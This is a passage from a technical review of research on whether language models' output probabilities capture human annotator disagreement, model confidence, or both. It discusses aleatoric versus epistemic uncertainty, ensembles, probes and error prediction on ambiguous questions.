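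One way to get a distribution was to ask the model what proportion of annotators would say yes. The other was to ask it ten times which label annotators would most likely choose, and count the answers. The stated proportions came closer to the human split than the counts did in 93% of comparisons on a random sample of items, and in 98% on the contentious items. The counts usually predicted the majority label better.

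Ni and colleagues also compared chat models trained on human feedback with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. On a random sample of items the results were mixed, but on contentious items the reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason longer rarely helped, but asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their results. In a small sample of cases where the two types gave different predictions, those of the reasoning models mostly rested on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

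Even the better models did poorly on contentious items. The minority share on these items was always between one third and one half, so a fixed guess of 50% would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models' errors, averaged over model sizes, ranged from 19 to 29 points depending on the dataset and prompt. Guessing 50% would do badly on ordinary items, but the comparison suggests that the models often predicted a lopsided split when people were almost evenly divided.

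These results are a reason not to infer human variation from a model's output probabilities. Sampling many answers estimates those probabilities, and here it captured human disagreement less accurately than asking the model about it directly. A model can evidently contain information about disagreement that doesn't show in the spread of its answers.

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a model is asked which label annotators would most likely choose. If it is confident that 60% of them would say yes, it should answer yes every time. Any spread in its answers would reflect doubt about which label is more popular, which is closer to the confidence reading. So what the output probabilities mean depends on the question as well as the training.

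Two studies from 2026 that asked models for their own label also found large gaps. Riedler and colleagues read the probabilities directly and found mean total variation distances from the human distribution of 0.19 to 0.34 when the premise was a text and 0.39 to 0.56 when it was an image. Part of that distance is again noise in the human figures.

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers from each of four language models for each of 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions. They measured how far each model's answers were from the human distribution using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like TVD, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The divergence was 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for the best of the four, Qwen3-8B. A much smaller RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions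 scored 0.30. Its entropy correlated with human entropy at 0.47, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the four language models.

Larger models are not reliably better at reflecting human disagreement. Ni and colleagues found that size generally helped, but more with predicting the majority label than with contentious items. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz (2026) used social media posts to test models that accept images and text. The larger models tended to do best where annotators agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where annotators disagreed. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that larger language models were more confident than smaller ones and further from the human annotations.

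### Training models on human variation

Researchers can give a model direct evidence of disagreement by replacing the single label in the loss with the full human distribution:

−Σ *h*(*k*; *x*) log *f*(*k*; *x*)

Here *h*(*k*; *x*) is again the share of people who choose label *k*. For the comment with 70 toxic labels and 30 harmless ones, this is the same average loss as before, and its minimum is still at 0.7. Each text now has its own target, so the model no longer has to infer variation from similar texts.

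When Kohli trained DeBERTa this way on ChaosNLI, the correlation between model and human entropy rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Accuracy hardly changed. Expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels rose from 0.036 to 0.098, so the model was worse calibrated by that measure even though its probabilities were closer to the human distribution.

Kohli also tried label smoothing, an alternative that needs no extra annotators. For every item, it takes the same amount of probability from the gold label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. This brought the model's probabilities closer to the human distribution on average, but the correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every smoothing strength. The model became less certain overall without learning which items people disagree about.

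Collecting more annotations can also correct wrong majority labels, so a model may improve without learning about disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by training some models on the new majority labels and others on the full distributions. On digits that annotators disagreed about, models trained on full distributions matched the annotators much more closely. Their confidence also fell more consistently on images that annotators were unsure about. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that results on simple digit images may not carry over to language.

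Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, applied the idea to next-word prediction, where many continuations are reasonable. They used passages for which about 40 people had guessed each next word. Before any extra training, Mistral-7B's predictions had a mean total variation distance of 0.81 from the human guesses. Training on the word that actually came next left the distance at 0.81, training on the most popular guess reduced it to 0.56, and training on all the guesses reduced it to 0.50. Two halves of the human group differed from each other by 0.44, so the model trained on all the guesses was almost as close to people as people were to one another. But on a small set of factual questions with one right answer, Mistral-7B did worse than before.

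## Whether one distribution can do both jobs

When Kohli trained a model on human label distributions, its predictions came closer to people's answers but were less well calibrated against majority labels. Baan and colleagues expect this sort of conflict when one distribution has to express both confidence and human disagreement, and they explain it with the older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and more training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, so more data or a better model could reduce it.

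In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster. The forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, which is roughly aleatoric uncertainty, or may give 20% as a best estimate based on very little data, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty. They note that a single probability distribution does not distinguish the two.

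Baan and colleagues match the human-variation reading with aleatoric uncertainty and the confidence reading with epistemic uncertainty, but the match is rough. A model that predicts the exact split in people's labels for a comment has no epistemic uncertainty left about it, yet no label it picks is certain to match a random annotator's. Some human disagreement is also reducible, because people can learn the shape of the Earth and a questioner can clarify a vague question.

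### What the authors recommend

Baan and colleagues reserve the predictive distribution for human variation, so they need other ways to estimate the risk of error. They take the idea of a separate error-predicting module from machine translation, where similar modules estimate translation quality. The module can use both the classifier's probabilities and properties of the text.

Another option is a Bayesian method, which keeps a range of plausible models instead of one. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it, for instance with an ensemble of separately trained networks. If the networks label a comment differently, the training data probably did not determine its label. Researchers can also measure how far a new text is from the training data, since training on film reviews gives a classifier little basis for labelling a legal contract.

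Such estimates are hard to test directly because nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. Baan and colleagues suggest testing them through selective answering instead. The system withholds the answers with the highest estimated risk, and if the estimates are good, accuracy on the remaining answers should rise.

Baan and colleagues make an exception for datasets with prescriptive annotation, which Röttger and colleagues distinguished from descriptive annotation in 2022. Prescriptive annotation asks all annotators to apply one consistent belief, as in "Does this comment break rule 4?", while descriptive annotation encourages them to record their own beliefs, as in "Do you find this comment offensive?" Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement counts as error, so the probabilities have no legitimate variation to represent. Baan and colleagues think developers could then safely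 train the predictive distribution to express confidence, for example by minimising expected calibration error (ECE) directly.

### A formal argument for separation

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that a model's probabilities alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Let *p*∗ be the true distribution over answers and *p* the model's distribution. They define

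total uncertainty = H(*p*∗) + KL(*p*∗‖*p*)

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, −Σ *p*∗(*k*) log *p*∗(*k*), which is 0 when only one answer is right. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*∗(*k*) log(*p*∗(*k*) / *p*(*k*)), which is 0 only when the model's distribution equals the true one. Tomov and colleagues use the first term as the aleatoric part and the second as the epistemic part.

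Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of two answers. If the true distribution is also (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and the error term is 0. If only the first answer is right, the true distribution is (1, 0), the entropy is 0 and the error term is 1 × log(1 / 0.5) = log 2. The model's output and the sum of the two terms are the same in both cases, even though the model's probabilities are correct only in the first.

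The proof extends this to any prediction over *K* labels. The error is 0 if the truth equals the prediction, but at least log *K* if the only right answer is the label with the lowest predicted probability, since that probability is at most 1/*K*. No formula that uses only the model's probabilities, such as their entropy or a recalibrated version of them, can distinguish these two cases.

This result concerns what one can infer from the probabilities for a single input when the truth could be anything. The probabilities can still be informative on average. If, in some application, most predictions that spread probability evenly come from ambiguous questions, an operator can learn that from experience.

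Entropy does track error when each question has one right answer. The error term then reduces to the log loss, which is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely cannot have given much to the right answer, so high entropy guarantees a substantial error. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small one, because the model may be confidently wrong. But confident mistakes must be rare if the average loss is low. A probability of 0.1 on the right answer gives a loss of 2.3, so a model with an average loss of 0.1 can go that low on at most about 4% of questions.

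This supports the exception for prescriptive datasets, whose guidelines define the aleatoric term as 0. Tomov and colleagues add that ambiguity causes trouble only when its extent is unknown. For example, if every answer to a question were known to be equally likely, an even prediction would indicate success and a peaked one would indicate error.

### Testing the argument on questions with several answers

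To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions, so they adapted two existing question sets into MAQA∗, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA∗, with 2,553. For each possible answer, they counted the English Wikipedia passages that contained both the answer and a keyword from the question, using a language model to check that each passage stated the relevant fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives a "true" distribution of 0.67 and 0.33.

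They then checked how well several uncertainty scores ranked questions by the model's actual error. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups. Ensemble disagreement compares three different language models. The third type of score comes from a probe, a small network trained to predict the error from a model's internal activations. The table gives the probability of ranking a pair of questions correctly, where 0.5 is chance, across six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They treat the trivia questions in TriviaQA as having single answers.

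| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA∗ | MAQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

Tomov and colleagues describe performance on the ambiguous sets as close to random, which is fair for MAQA∗ but slightly understates performance on AmbigQA∗. The probe result matters for Baan and colleagues' proposal because a probe is a simple kind of separate error predictor. The proof does not cover probes, since they use more than the output probabilities, but the probes did only slightly better than the other scores.

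The Wikipedia counts are a weak point. They measure how often a fact appears in text, not how often people give it as an answer, so the benchmark is relevant to human label variation only by analogy. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions, but Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies, even with unlimited data.

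The counts also make some correct behaviour look like error. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its error term is about 0.9, using the 0.01 that Tomov and colleagues substitute for the probability of an answer the model never gives. A model that is right only half the time on a question with one right answer has a lower error term, 0.69. Repeating a single answer is common, as the chat-tuned models did so on most questions. The high error term for "Elsa" is a reason to distrust the model only for someone who wants the full range of answers rather than just a correct one.

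### What this means for ensembles

The argument is also a problem for ensembles, one of the methods that Baan and colleagues recommend. Researchers usually measure disagreement in an ensemble by mutual information, which is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose one member outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of log 2, while each member's entropy is 0. The mutual information is therefore log 2, the highest possible value for two labels, even though the average prediction is exactly right if people are evenly divided.

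How serious this is depends on what epistemic uncertainty means. Tomov and colleagues define it as distance from the truth, and by that definition the ensemble had none. But neither member's prediction reflected the division among people, and the average was right only because their errors cancelled. If epistemic uncertainty means doubt about which model is correct, the ensemble had a lot of it, and a high score was appropriate.

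Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers should keep these ideas apart. They treat mutual information as an estimate of how much a model's uncertainty would fall with more data, and show that it can be a poor one. How well the model predicts is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by comparing its predictions with outside evidence. On this view, Tomov and colleagues tested ensembles for something that mutual information does not measure. Their result is still a practical warning, because people who use uncertainty scores generally want to know whether to trust the prediction.

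Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, identifies a problem that does not depend on the distance definition. Suppose a moderation dataset contains no comments in a certain dialect. More comments from the same source will never show how speakers of that dialect understand a phrase, though a few examples from elsewhere might. This uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, yet collecting more of the same data cannot reduce it. Young also proves that ensemble members can converge on the same prediction while such uncertainty remains. Under other conditions, their disagreement reflects the random values their training started from.

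Disagreement between models can still help identify wrong answers. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), when a model's sampled answers were nearly all alike, other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. This difference shrank as the model's answers became more varied. Ensembles therefore seem to help most with confident mistakes, and less where several answers may be acceptable.

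A different approach, which Johnson and colleagues use in *Experts Don't Cheat*, is to train a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question. A model might give toxic and harmless 0.5 each for a text. If those probabilities reflect an even split among annotators, one annotator's label should not change the prediction for the next. If they reflect uncertainty about which label all the annotators would choose, the first label would make the model certain of the next. The distribution over single labels is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the distribution over pairs differs. The method needs at least two labels for the same text.

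Developers can also give a model separate outputs for annotator disagreement and epistemic uncertainty, as *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does. Training the first output on disagreement labels raised its correlation score from 0.523 to 0.785. The second output's score stayed at about 0.28 with or without those labels, so the two outputs were independent, but the epistemic signal was weak.

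### Whether information about ambiguity helps to predict errors

If ambiguity makes uncertainty scores misleading, an error predictor should improve when given information about which questions are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), which cites Baan and colleagues' paper, tested this with six uncertainty metrics, five language models and three question sets. The baseline is a small network that uses the metrics to predict whether an answer is wrong. The main alternative combines two networks, one specialised for ambiguous questions and the other for unambiguous ones, and weights them by an estimate of the question's ambiguity.

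They report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much a system gains by withholding its most doubtful answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Questions and metrics | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Ambiguity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
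| AmbigQA, all six metrics | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six metrics | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The gains are large when the predictor uses only semantic entropy and small when it uses all six metrics. A second design, which adds a penalty for ambiguity to the error score, did somewhat better on TriviaQA, reaching 0.813 with all six metrics and predicted ambiguity.

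Oddly, predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels themselves. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The TriviaQA labels also came from a language model, so some may be wrong. But the ambiguity estimate is built from uncertainty scores, so it may also pick up signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. A result on TriviaQA supports this, since predicted ambiguity raised the score of one of the weaker metrics from 0.204 to 0.568, while the labels left it at 0.196. The results with labels are therefore the cleaner test of whether ambiguity matters. With all six metrics, the labels added only 0.020 on AmbigQA and 0.001 on TriviaQA.

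The scores for these two sets are probably optimistic as well, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final results. On the third set, NCQA, the labels raised the combined score from 0.499 to 0.967, but this is little evidence that two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. NCQA has yes-or-no questions, and both answers count as correct when the evidence conflicts, so if a question is known to be ambiguous, the answer is known to be right. The set also has only 234 training questions.

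Aziz, who co-wrote the position paper, has also tried a more direct way to predict errors. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) sample ten answers from a model and have a separate judge decide whether each is adequate. The confidence score is the share of adequate answers. A model whose answers to "What is a date?" describe a fruit, a calendar day and a romantic meeting gets full confidence, although its semantic entropy would be high. This score predicted errors better than semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. However, the models that answered were from the older OPT family, and for reading-comprehension questions the judge was a newer model, Mistral-Nemo, so some of the improvement may come from the judge understanding the passage better.

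### Evidence that one distribution can serve both purposes

Some models' probabilities carry information about both error and human disagreement. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 30 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. On 421 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, every model had an expected calibration error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty. The models' uncertainty also tended to rise with the entropy of people's answers, though the correlations were weak to moderate. Moore and colleagues conclude that models are often calibrated and aligned with human uncertainty at the same time.

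The type of question probably explains much of this. When people disagree about a general-knowledge question, many of them are likely to be guessing, and a fact that few people know may also be rare in a model's training text. Human disagreement and model error then have a common cause, so one distribution can reflect both. On the entailment items of Riedler and colleagues, by contrast, people often disagreed while confident in their answers. The survey questions in ProtoQA, modelled on the game show *Family Feud*, have several legitimate answers, and ignorance plays little part. Moore and colleagues found only very weak correlations with human uncertainty on these questions, and almost none when models answered the general-knowledge questions in their own words. Even where there is a correlation, the model's probabilities may not match the shares of people who give each answer.

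Tuning the models to follow instructions generally reduced both their calibration on multiple-choice questions and their correlation with human uncertainty. The models' internal activations held more information about human disagreement than their output did. For Gemma 2 9B, a probe of the activations reached a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

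Baan and colleagues allow for findings like these. They compare testing a model for a property it wasn't designed to have to probing a network for linguistic information it wasn't explicitly trained to store. Finding some calibration and some resemblance to human disagreement in one model does not refute their claim that relying on one distribution is limiting, but it does mean the model's probabilities may be good enough for some purposes, particularly where questions have one right answer.

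Their proposal also has a difficulty, because a model's distribution may be narrow when a question is ambiguous. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has one question with a single answer, one with several valid answers and one that lacks the context needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models. Semantic entropy's average prediction rejection ratio across the models was 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several answers and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

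The two declines have opposite causes. When *N* answers are equally valid, a good model may give each a probability of 1/*N*, so correct answers look uncertain. When a question was ambiguous, the models tended to pick one interpretation and answer consistently, so their uncertainty looked low. They almost never asked for clarification. The scoring explains part of the second decline, because Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. They also left out reasoning models, which may behave differently.

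On the human-variation reading, a confident distribution can therefore hide that people would understand a question in several ways. A separate error predictor might flag the answer as risky, but it would not supply the missing interpretations. The model's own distribution would have to change to include them, probably through training on answers from people who read the question differently.
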